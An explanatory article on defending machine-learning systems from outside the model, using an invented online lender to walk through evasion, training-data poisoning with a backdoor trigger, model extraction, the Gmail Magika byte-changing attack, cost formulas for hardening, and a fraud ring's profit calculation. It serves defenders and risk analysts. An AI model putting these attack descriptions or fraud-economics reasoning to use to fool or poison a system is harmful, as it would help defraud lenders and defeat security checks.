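# Defending machine-learning systems from outside the model (exogenous mitigation)

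## What does it mean to defend a machine-learning system from outside the model?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns statistical patterns from past examples and applies them to new ones, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. People who want a particular answer from such a model can exploit this by crafting an input that the model gets wrong, tampering with the examples it learns from, or copying it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. Most of these defences try to improve the model. Exogenous mitigation instead leaves the model alone and changes what surrounds it, either by taking away something the attacker needs or by changing how the model's output becomes a decision.

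Suppose an online lender's model judges 100,000 applications a month and gets 95% of the ordinary ones right. Fraudsters have crafted 1,000 of the applications, or 1%, to obtain loans that nobody will repay. These figures are illustrative. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) uses the same two percentages in a worked example, and the monthly volume is invented. The model makes about 4,950 mistakes on the 99,000 honest applications, none of them caused deliberately. But the fraudsters choose their applications because the model gets them wrong, so the lender can't tell from the 95% how many of those 1,000 will get through.

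The model only estimates the chance of repayment from the details on the form. It is one part of the decision system, which also includes a website that opens accounts, a check of identity documents, a rule that turns the estimate into a yes or a no, an underwriter who reads the large or odd cases, a department that pays out the money and a desk that hears appeals. The lender doesn't lose money on a wrong estimate until a payment goes out, and a person or another part of the system could stop the payment at several points before then.

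The system around a model can also be the weak point. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe trying to break deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have fixed them. In one pattern, the first model let an invalid input through, and the models after it acted on inputs they were not designed to handle.

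### What an attacker can do to the lender

Evasion means crafting an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong. The textbook version has a formula. Write x for the list of numbers that describes an input, f for the model and y for the right answer. The attacker looks for an altered input A(x) such that

‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(A(x)) ≠ y.

In words, the alteration stays within a limit ε on some measure of distance, and the model's answer is wrong. The limit makes sense for photographs, where it represents a change too small to notice. It suits the lender's case poorly, because a fraudster can invent an employer, a salary or a whole person, and nobody at the lender has a truthful original to compare with the form. Evtimov and colleagues argue that most attackers of real systems cannot make tiny, exact changes to what the model receives, and are not limited to small changes either. Evasion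 in the broad sense therefore includes crafted inputs of any kind.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a real case similar to the lender's. Several American states used face recognition from a company called ID.me to verify the identity of people who claimed unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check with masks, deepfakes, or photographs and videos of other people.

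Poisoning happens earlier, in the model's training data. Suppose the lender retrains its model every quarter on its own repayment records. A fraud ring takes out a few hundred small loans, names the same fictitious employer on each, and repays them all on time. After the next retraining, naming that employer raises an applicant's score, and the ring applies for large loans. Checking the repayment labels would not reveal the attack, because the borrowers did repay. Specialists call this kind of planted trigger a backdoor. The attacker must control both some of the training data and the later application, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature requires both. In cruder forms of poisoning, attackers flip the labels so that defaults look like repayments, or degrade the model until it is useless to everyone.

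The third attack is model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. An attacker files many applications with varied details, records each answer, and trains a second model on the applications and answers. A rival lender might want the copy for its own sake, while fraudsters can test forged applications on it as often as they like and send the lender only the ones that pass. This works because an input that fools one model will often fool another that does the same task, a property called transferability. Researchers used this method to get past an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. Vassilev and colleagues class extraction as a privacy attack, while Raff and colleagues use "inversion" for both the theft of a model and the recovery of its training data.

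How hard a system is to defend depends on what the attacker can see. White-box access means full knowledge of the model's internals, such as an employee would have after leaving with the model file and training data. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs, as anyone who fills in the form can. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing what kind of model the lender uses but not its parameters. Black-box attackers can learn more from a website that displays a numerical score than from one that answers only yes or no. Researchers study the white-box case largely because it is the worst one. It also occurs in practice when a company ships its model inside a product. Raff and colleagues cite the antivirus program Cylance, which home users could buy and take apart.

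### Why the lender cannot simply patch the model

When someone finds a programming mistake in ordinary software, a programmer usually corrects it with a small local change and the vendor sends the corrected version to everyone. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain why this routine breaks down for machine learning. Data shaped the model's behaviour, so there is rarely a faulty line to correct. The nearest equivalent is to retrain the model differently, and the results can be poor. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers less vulnerable to subtle noise. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, it needed additional training on over a billion images, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time.

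Another obstacle is that making a model resist one kind of attack may make it more vulnerable to another. For example, a defence against images that hide a tank might make it easier to trick the model into detecting tanks that aren't there. And if the lender bought its model from a vendor and tuned it on its own customers' data, the vendor can no longer send every client the same correction, or use a file's digital fingerprint to confirm which clients are safe. The competition result is some years old, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still considered it an open problem to design models that resist evasion without losing accuracy.

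CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the difficulty in vulnerability note VU#425163, published in March 2020. The note lists no vendors because its subject is an algorithm, gradient descent, rather than a product. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors on the training examples. Formally, training looks for parameters θ that minimise the expected loss E[L(f(θ, x), y)], where L measures how far the network's answer f(θ, x) is from the correct answer y. In practice, training stops once the parameters are good enough. CERT/CC states that someone can then take an input x and find another, x′, within a small distance ε of it, to which the network gives an arbitrarily different label. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing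 time.

CERT/CC limits the note to models trained by gradient descent, but a lender with a simpler model is probably vulnerable too. By 2004, researchers had shown how to craft emails that get past linear spam filters.

CERT/CC says it is "unaware of a specific practical solution", but its general advice is to combine adversarial training with standard defence in depth. In adversarial training, the developer adds deliberately perturbed examples to the training data, which makes attacks considerably harder but doesn't guarantee protection. Defence in depth means deploying the model, like other software, in surroundings that protect it. These surroundings can help because, as CERT/CC notes, a model takes less effort to fool when an attacker has more access to it or more ways of interacting with it. A defender who restricts access should therefore be able to make attacks harder. However, CERT/CC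 rejects defences that only process the data before it reaches the model, saying that they fail once the attacker knows about them.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) sorts vulnerabilities by level of abstraction: a particular configuration, an implementation, a protocol or an algorithm. Existing practice handles implementation flaws well. For example, developers can patch a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, like any other bug. But every system built on a flawed algorithm inherits the flaw. When cryptographic algorithms such as MD5 were broken, engineers could replace them with sounder ones, but no such replacement is available for neural networks.

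They also distinguish a fix from a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but reduces its impact, for example by filtering traffic or segmenting a network to make the flaw harder to exploit. Most of the available defenses for the lender's model are mitigations.

### Two ways of working around the model

An exogenous mitigation, or outside defence, is a measure that lowers the risk of an attack without changing the model. Here "model" means both the trained predictor and the procedure that trains it. The opposite is model hardening, which changes the predictor or its training so that attacks succeed less often.

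One branch of exogenous mitigation limits the attacker. The lender might refuse to score an application until the applicant has linked a verified bank account, much as Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before letting anyone use a model. The model would still approve the same forgeries, but fewer would reach it. The fraudster would also use up an account on each attempt, which raises the work factor, meaning the effort and money an attack takes.

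The other branch alters the decision system. For example, the lender might hold the money for any large first loan until an underwriter has phoned the applicant's employer. The forged application would still get its high score, but the score alone would no longer release the money. Raff and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from live Twitter messages and that users taught to produce racist ones. Nobody signed off on its updates. They argue that curating the incoming data and reviewing each new version before release would have been a small burden compared with the public embarrassment or the work of making Tay robust. Either kind of measure means some extra paperwork or delay for honest applicants, and whether that burden is smaller than the burden of hardening the model depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

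Whether a defense works inside or outside the model is a separate question from whether it is a fix or a mitigation. Adversarial training changes the model but leaves the flaw in place, so it acts like a mitigation even though it works inside the model. Spring and colleagues count retiring a vulnerable system as a fix, so if the lender scraps the model and goes back to underwriters, it has applied a fix without changing any of the model's parameters.

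"Exogenous mitigation" is not a standard term, so anyone searching for the idea will need other words. Raff and colleagues use "extrinsic risk reduction", Evtimov and colleagues use "system-level defenses", and Lohn and Hoffman refer to non-patch mitigations. Raff and colleagues also draw a related distinction between security, which covers the whole infrastructure of maintaining, validating and deploying a model, and robustness, which covers the specific mechanisms that weaken adversarial attacks.

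In NIST's catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues group mitigations by the class of attack each one addresses, not by whether it works inside or outside the model. Under poisoning, they list changes to the training algorithm alongside access controls on the data and records of where the data came from. Under evasion, the three families of defence they single out as resilient (adversarial training, a noise-based method called randomized smoothing, and formal verification) all concern the predictor itself. A lender who read only the evasion section would find little about accounts, payout rules or underwriters.

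### Borderline cases

In most doubtful cases, one can tell whether a measure is outside the model by asking whether the lender could install it without changing the trained predictor or its training procedure.

An input filter counts as a defense from outside the model, even when the filter is itself a trained model. The lender can put a second model in front of the first to flag suspicious applications, without changing the first. The filter still has the weakness that CERT/CC describes, and a fraudster who knows about the filter can look for an application that gets past both models.

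Retraining a model on attacks changes the model itself, so it doesn't count as defending it from outside. If a lender's fraud department collects and labels last month's forgeries, then retrains the model to recognise them, the lender has hardened its model, no matter how much of the work happened elsewhere in the company.

Defences that involve training data are harder to classify, because any change to the data changes the next predictor. Restricting who may write to the repayment records, or signing each record cryptographically so that tampering shows, is an outside defence because it keeps the attacker's material away from the training procedure without changing the procedure itself. Rewriting the procedure to give less weight to extreme records is hardening. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that outputs reveal little about any one person's data, is an outside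 defence when the lender adds noise to the answers it sends out, but not when it adds noise during training.

Some defenses are hard to classify by whether they work with a frozen model. Raff and colleagues include quarterly retraining among their design measures, since an attack prepared against the old model may fail against the new one, but a frozen model can't be retrained. Randomized smoothing can leave the parameters unchanged, but it runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which in effect creates a new predictor. It seems more sensible to make an exception to the test and call smoothing hardening.

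Whether a defense is inside or outside the model doesn't determine whether it works. Evtimov and colleagues discuss an attack in which someone projects images of stop signs, pedestrians or lane markers onto the road, causing a self-driving car to stop or veer out of its lane. The manufacturer can retrain the car's model on such projections, or leave it unchanged and add a second model that rejects them. Either defense will often stop that attack, but attackers then move on to another and the manufacturer has to respond again.

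## When does it pay to change the system instead of hardening the model?

A lender that hardens its model pays for the training once, but hardening also causes continuing wrong answers for honest applicants. Defending the model from outside adds friction instead. Raff and colleagues give a formula for when hardening is worthwhile, and it extends easily to outside defences. However, the formula needs realistic figures for hardening, which have changed little since 2024.

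### What hardening costs now

The best public records are for image classifiers. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks hardened models and tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacks have altered them. The busiest leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. There, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

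The leading CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 94.78% and 0% for an ordinary model. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into a thousand classes, the leading model has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68% against attacks with half the perturbation allowance. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no models on the list from after 2024. Progress used to be faster. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reported that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% over six years.

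The leading CIFAR-10 model seems to lose only about one point of clean accuracy, but it is a much larger network than the ordinary one in the same table. Bunzel therefore compared 186 hardened models with several kinds of ordinary model. Where published figures were available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the average loss on each of four tests was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. A company free to choose any design would compare against the best ordinary model, and by that standard the ten most robust models lose about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. These gaps are approximate because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources and did not retrain any models.

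Clean accuracy doesn't capture everything a model loses through hardening. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 heavily fogged images, an ordinary model scored 74.4% and three hardened ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption. Robust accuracy also tends to fall as attacks improve. Bunzel gives the second model in the CIFAR-10 table a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, probably because they record the result of the strongest attack anyone has reported.

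The compute needed for training is harder to estimate. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the model at the top of the CIFAR-10 table, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Each training step first runs a ten-step attack on the images the model is about to learn from, so it takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) gives an equivalent figure of 27 times the compute of classifying an image once, compared with about three times for an ordinary training step. The leading model also learned from 300 million synthetic images, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Raff and colleagues quote a multiple of 100 to over 1,000 for hardening. A ninefold increase per step reaches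 that range only if the hardened model also needs a bigger network or far more data, as the leading model did.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, even with more computing, robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer matches its label. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

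Hardening can take much less compute when a developer starts from a finished model or has a narrow task. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hardened a 20-billion-parameter image-and-text model with 9,000 rounds of extra training on one machine with four processors. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested text classifiers, including spam filters, against an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which fragments of text to change. Adversarial training brought that attack's success rate below 10% in all 16 spam runs. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack that changes fragments at random, no model of any size reached that threshold, so a developer has to guess in advance how strong the attacker will be.

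None of these experiments involved loan applications, so a lender would have to measure the loss on its own data. The worked example below assumes a loss of ten points, which is within Bunzel's range for matched architectures.

### The break-even point

Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of applications that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. An ordinary error costs c_n and an adversarial one costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The expected cost per decision is then

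ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

hardened model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

In each line the first term is the cost of errors on honest applications and the second is the cost of attacks. Setting the two lines equal and cancelling what they share leaves

p c_a(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is what hardening saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on honest applicants. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy at which hardening still breaks even:

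z* = p c_a A / (c_n(1 − p) + p c_a).

With the lender's 95% accuracy and a 1% attack rate, z* is 0.95 points if both kinds of error cost the same. Raff and colleagues calculate that the hardened model must then be at least 94.05% accurate. Hardened image classifiers rarely come that close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. If an adversarial error costs ten times as much, z* rises to about 8.7 points, and hardening would be worthwhile in some of Bunzel's tests but not others. If it costs a hundred times as much, z* is about 48 points, far above any of Bunzel's averages.

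Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic, and give a loan as an example. An honest borrower who should have been refused may still repay, or a court may make them, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. They expect the costs in such a case to differ by orders of magnitude.

The paper's derivation contains two errors. The left side of Equation 2 should have c_n z instead of c_n. Equation 3, which includes the cost of training, should add the cost of attacks on the hardened model instead of subtracting it. The numerical example and the final formula in the text both follow from the corrected equations, so the errors are probably typographical.

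A third discrepancy affects the results. In the text, a hardened model stops every attack, but in the equation, attacks succeed at the hardened model's ordinary error rate, which would be 15% for a lender that loses ten points of accuracy. If hardening stops every attack, z* = p c_a / (c_n(1 − p)), or about 1.0 and 10.1 points in the first two cases. In the third, the result is over 100 points, so hardening would be worthwhile at any loss of accuracy. Both versions seem to overstate the benefit of hardening. The best CIFAR-10 model gets about 26% of attacked images wrong, even though those attackers keep to a limit that a fraudster could ignore.

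The formula also contradicts one of the paper's conclusions. Raff and colleagues write that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and they consider this a drawback because hardening would degrade a poor model further. But in their equation z* grows with A, because an inaccurate hardened model lets more attacks through. The benefit is therefore greatest when the ordinary model is accurate. If hardening stopped every attack, A would not affect the comparison.

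Training costs matter less than one might expect for a system that makes many decisions. Write D for the extra cost of training, spread over all the decisions the model makes before its next retraining. Hardening pays when

D < p c_a(A − z) − c_n(1 − p)z.

For a lender with z = 0.10 and c_a = 100 c_n, the right side is about 0.75 c_n. Over a quarter with 300,000 applications, the extra training would cancel the gain only if it cost as much as 225,000 ordinary errors. When the two kinds of error cost the same, the right side is negative, so the extra training wouldn't help even if it were free.

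### Adding an outside defence to the formula

Suppose now that the lender leaves the model alone and adds a check that stops a share r of the attacks. The check also costs f per decision in friction, which covers staff time, delays and honest applicants who give up. The cost per decision becomes

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + (1 − r)p c_a + f.

Compared with doing nothing, the check saves the lender r p c_a and costs f, so it is worthwhile when f is less than r p c_a. This example uses invented values of r = 0.8 and f = 0.05 c_n. At that value of f, the friction costs slightly more over a month than all the ordinary model's mistakes on honest applications. The table gives the cost per decision in units of c_n, with z = 0.10 as before.

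| Cost of an adversarial error | No defence | Hardening | Outside defence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as an ordinary error | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 times | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 times | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When an adversarial error costs the lender the same as an ordinary one, no defence is cheapest. When it costs ten times as much, the outside defence is cheapest, and hardening is slightly worse than no defence. At a hundred times, hardening and the outside defence are almost equal, and using both is cheapest. With these inputs, the outside defence becomes worthwhile when an adversarial error costs about 6 times as much as an ordinary one, adding hardening becomes worthwhile at about 58 times, and hardening alone is never the cheapest choice.

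That last result depends heavily on z. If hardening reduced accuracy by two points instead of ten, its cost in the middle row would fall to 0.08, making it better than the outside defence. If 26% of attacks got past the hardened model, as on CIFAR-10, the cost of hardening in the bottom row would be 0.41, making it worse than the outside defence. The last column also relies on the two defences failing independently, which is optimistic if the forgeries that pass the check are also the best at fooling the model.

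Raff and colleagues recommend against hardening for most companies. The formula supports this advice where adversarial errors cost about as much as ordinary ones, or where attacks are very rare. It doesn't show that a company in that position should buy an outside defence, because doing nothing may be cheaper still. Where an attack is expensive, the choice depends on r and f. Raff and colleagues concede that outside defences create friction for users and work for staff, but don't estimate either quantity.

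The share of attacks, p, is also hard to know. They suggest auditing a random sample of decisions with careful labelling to put an upper bound on p. If auditors examine n applications and find no forgery, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At c_a = 100 c_n, the lender's outside defence pays once p exceeds 0.0625%, and hardening pays from about 0.118%. To show that neither pays, auditors would need to examine about 4,800 applications without finding a forgery, and they would have to be able to recognise one. The result would also go out of date, because fraudsters send more applications to a lender that keeps paying.

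### Which attacks are realistic?

To apply the formula to different attacks, Raff and colleagues sort them into nine cells by the attacker's aim and access. They call an attack "realistic" if it has a reasonable chance of working and "solvable" if an existing technique can handle it without hardening the model. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the defender is negligent. An "impractical" attack requires so much information that the attacker would do better to try something else.

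| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | unrealistic | unrealistic | impractical |
| Model theft and recovery of training data | solvable | solvable | impractical |
| Evasion | realistic | realistic | impractical |

Raff and colleagues based the entries on their judgement of an average company, not any particular one. They consider poisoning unrealistic partly because a company can check who labels its data and return to older copies, so that judgement depends on how well the company does both. They also doubt that thieves would copy a model when they could build one, but that doubt applies less to a fraudster who only wants a model to practise on.

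Raff and colleagues argue that anyone with enough access for a white-box attack has easier options. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans unnoticed could simply change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Malware writers can hide a program's contents with off-the-shelf "packing" tools, without computing anything about the detector. Attacks become less reliable when the attacker has less access. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which gray-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full access.

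They also examine eight cases, mainly from the research organisation MITRE's public list of attacks on AI systems. Three are academic experiments that they think would achieve little in practice. One team copied a translation service for a single pair of languages, but the service covers more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would take over 5,000 such attacks. Another put a printed sticker on a hat to defeat face recognition. The sticker worked much less well on other recognition models, and a guard would notice it. A third fooled a voice-recognition login with a sound played during speech, but apparently only in a known room at a set distance from the microphone.

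In three more cases, outsiders found a weakness and told the company. The companies were Proofpoint, whose email filter had other layers that kept working; a face-recognition company that had left its training data and code exposed through a misconfigured web service; and the antivirus company Cylance. The remaining two cases are a $77 million invoice fraud that got past a Chinese tax office's face check, and Google's 2011 complaint that Microsoft's search engine Bing was copying its results, which Microsoft denied.

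Eight selected cases can't establish how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues left out attacks carried out entirely by hand, such as the one on the chatbot Tay, and these probably threaten a lender more than optimised noise does. The cases better support the narrower claim that the cheapest remedy often lies outside the model. After the data leak, for example, Raff and colleagues would harden the model, but they would also keep the original data offline and have the service answer only "match" or "no match".

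### When the attacker has the model

Raff and colleagues do recommend hardening for some organisations. Banks and other financial firms offer attackers a large reward. Governments and their suppliers face hostile states, which have the resources to try many routes at once. A company whose models go into other companies' products may expose all its customers through one weakness. Raff and colleagues also expect hardening to become worthwhile for other organisations over time, because once a company has closed the easier routes, the model becomes the easiest way in. The online lender is a financial firm, so their general advice against hardening does not apply to it.

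The other exception is when an attacker has a copy of the model, whether stolen or bought from the company. Cylance's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a whitelist meant to prevent false alarms. A buyer could find the text the whitelist looked for and paste it into malware, which made the product classify the malware as harmless. Spammers had used a similar trick years earlier, padding their messages with words typical of legitimate email.

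An account check or a limit on queries can't stop someone who tests files on their own computer. Raff and colleagues consider hardening one of the few workable remedies in this case, and they say that Cylance reportedly used it as part of its response. The case also undercuts their table's claim that white-box evasion is impractical, since the attacker only had to buy the program. The part that failed was apparently the whitelist, which was added to correct the detector's mistakes, so a measure outside the model can itself create a vulnerability.

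Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues studied a similar exposure in Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Running Google's most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would take too many resources. Gmail therefore runs a quick check for known malware first, and then a router selects a specialised scanner to examine the file. The router uses Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so an attacker could compute on a laptop which bytes to change.

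The researchers tested the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes that could vary without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. To test the whole system, they emailed a malicious PDF between two of their own Gmail accounts, and it arrived. But they first had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it. This rule outside the model blocked the easiest version of the attack, and a victim may be less likely to open a file without an extension.

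Nasr and colleagues then tried changing the model, Magika. Adversarial training reduced its accuracy from 99% to 97% when they trained against changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15 bytes. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time. Retraining Magika privately from a different random start cut the attack's success at 10 bytes to 35%, but only until the attacker trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them.

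The version that Google deployed scrambles the input with one round of a standard encryption method, using a secret key, and the network learns to classify the scrambled bytes. One round reduced accuracy only slightly, while further rounds reduced it considerably. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded against the deployed version only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes.

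The fall from 90% to 20% overstates how much more robust the network became, because the attacker had the exact model in the first test and only imitations of it in the second. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still defeat the deployed model with a copy of it and its key, or by sending it a very large number of queries. Google changed the model, so this counts as hardening, but much of the protection comes from keeping the exact model out of attackers' hands.

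The choice is still consistent with the formula. The obvious outside defence would be to ignore the router and run every scanner on every file, which would make f enormous at Gmail's volume. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and reduces accuracy only slightly, so even a low rate of attacks can justify it.

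## What does a defender need to know about the attacker?

Before choosing a defence, a defender needs a threat model, which is an explicit statement of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, attackers who had the exact network that routes files in Gmail fooled it far more often than attackers who could only practise on imitations. Keeping the network secret therefore helped Google a lot, but secrecy would not help a company whose attackers already have a copy of its model.

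The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for this purpose. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) points out that researchers use such terms inconsistently. In one paper it quotes, a white-box attacker has the training data. In another, a white-box attacker has the model but not the data, and a third uses "gray-box" for much the same attacker. A lender will learn more by asking about each part of an attacker's capability separately.

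### The parts of attacker capability

The lender can start by finding out which employees have had the model file and whether the vendor sells the same model to others. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry about what outsiders can access. Only 7.7% said their model was publicly available, and 75.5% said outsiders had no access to it. But 48.1% had started from someone else's model and tuned it on their own data, so an attacker may be able to obtain the original model even when the tuned version is private.

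A defender also needs to know how much of the input the attacker can control. A fraudster can type any salary into a form but can't add entries to a credit bureau's files. For computer vision, Evtimov and colleagues compare how much effort different kinds of control take. Replacing the pixels of an image sent to a cloud service is trivial. Projecting a false object in front of a camera takes a particular set-up or expensive equipment, and designing a sticker that fools the model takes knowledge of the model's internals. Objects that fool depth sensors are even harder to make, and people are more likely to notice them.

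A defender also needs to know how many queries an attacker can make and whether the attacker sees the outputs. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Few set a limit in between, but researchers have mostly studied that range. Eight of 11 black-box evasion methods needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. In the same survey, 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but showed them no outputs, so an attacker would have to guess how the model responded.

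Training data is harder to keep away from outsiders than it appears. Although 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders couldn't reach theirs, more than half of this group used some data from public sources, where an attacker could plant material, and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from such sources. Anyone who takes out a loan adds to the lender's repayment records, even though those records are private.

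The survey doesn't cover the remaining parts, so the lender has to rely on its own fraud records. It needs to know how many different people an attacker can pretend to be, what each identity costs, and how much money and preparation time the attacker has. It also needs to know what happens to an attacker who gets caught. Someone who applies in their own name may get only one chance, while someone with many stolen passports can try again under another name.

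The survey is a rough guide for a lender. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and only 4.8% of respondents worked in finance or insurance. They also asked about the access that companies grant, but an attacker may gain more access through a leak or a break-in.

The table applies these parts to the lender. Most of the defences only reduce a capability, and an attacker with enough of another can often recover it.

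| What the attacker has | Outside defence | How the attacker might regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Keep the model and its training data on the lender's own servers | Bribe an employee, or train a copy on the lender's answers |
| Control over the input | Get salaries from the payroll provider instead of the form | Steal the identity of someone with a good salary |
| Many queries | Limit applications per person | Apply under more names, or practise on a copy |
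| Informative outputs | Answer only yes or no, after a delay | Compare the answers to many applications |
| Access to training data | Review new records before training on them | Repay small loans until the records look normal |
| Accounts and identities | Require documents and an established bank account | Break into accounts, or pay real people to apply |
| Money | Make every application cost the applicant something | Reinvest the proceeds of earlier fraud |
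| Time | Change the checks often | Automate the preparation |
| Little fear of being caught | Report fraud to the police and to other lenders | Work from abroad or under stolen names |

### Work factor and the cheapest route

Perfect security is usually impossible, so Evtimov and colleagues recommend making attacks as difficult as possible. They take the idea of work factor, the effort an attack requires, from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers. Ideally, a small effort by the defender forces a disproportionately large one on the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues add that a threat model should include a comparison of the attacker's effort with what the attacker stands to gain.

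The comparison can be written as a formula. Let G be the attacker's gain from a success, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, k its cost, d the chance of being caught, and L the loss that being caught would cause. An attempt pays when

sG > k + dL.

An attacker with several routes will choose the one with the largest surplus, so making the others harder changes nothing. If applicants can get a loan by exaggerating their salary, the lender gains little from training its model to resist forgeries that take a week of computing. The break-even formula for hardening treats p, the share of applications that are attacks, as fixed, but a defence that makes attacks unprofitable should reduce p, although some fraudsters may just move to another lender.

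Researchers often measure k by counting queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords, past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so a criminal in a hurry might have preferred the third-placed method.

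Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time. That omission could be serious. Their poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, not optimising an adversarial example. If he is right, a lender can raise the work factor considerably by comparing applications, because the fraudsters must then make each forgery different.

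### Two attackers at the lender

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lone applicant wants a $5,000 loan and doesn't intend to repay it. They apply in their own name and claim twice their real salary. The lie costs nothing, so k is zero, and it works half the time. There is a 20% chance that someone prosecutes the applicant or adds them to a fraud register, which would cost them $10,000. The expected gain is $2,500 and the expected loss is $2,000, so the attempt is profitable on average.

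If the lender gets salaries directly from payroll providers, the chance of success might fall to 10%. The expected gain would then be $500, far less than the risk. The lender could also pursue more fraudsters through the courts, since a 30% chance of being caught would make the original lie unprofitable. Limiting each person to one application would achieve almost nothing, because this person applies only once.

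Now suppose a ring has 500 stolen identities. Each application costs it $200, which covers the identity, a phone number and a bank account to receive the money. One in ten succeeds, and applications bring in $500 each on average, counting the failures. The ring has little to fear from being caught, because the names on the forms belong to its victims, so L is close to zero. Its total profit is $150,000.

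The defences that stop the lone applicant barely affect the ring. It can choose victims with good salaries, which the payroll provider will confirm. The threat of a fraud register doesn't deter it, because the victims would be the ones listed. Nor does a limit of one application per person, because the ring can apply under 500 different names.

The ring stops making money when its success rate falls below k/G, or 4%. The lender might push the rate below that by paying out only to an account that the named person has held for at least a year, since the ring would then also have to break into its victims' accounts. If this blocked three-quarters of the applications that would otherwise succeed, the success rate would fall to 2.5%, and each $200 application would bring in only $125 on average. The lender could also cap first loans at $1,500. That would reduce the expected gain per application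 to $150 without adding a check, but it would also restrict honest customers who need to borrow more.

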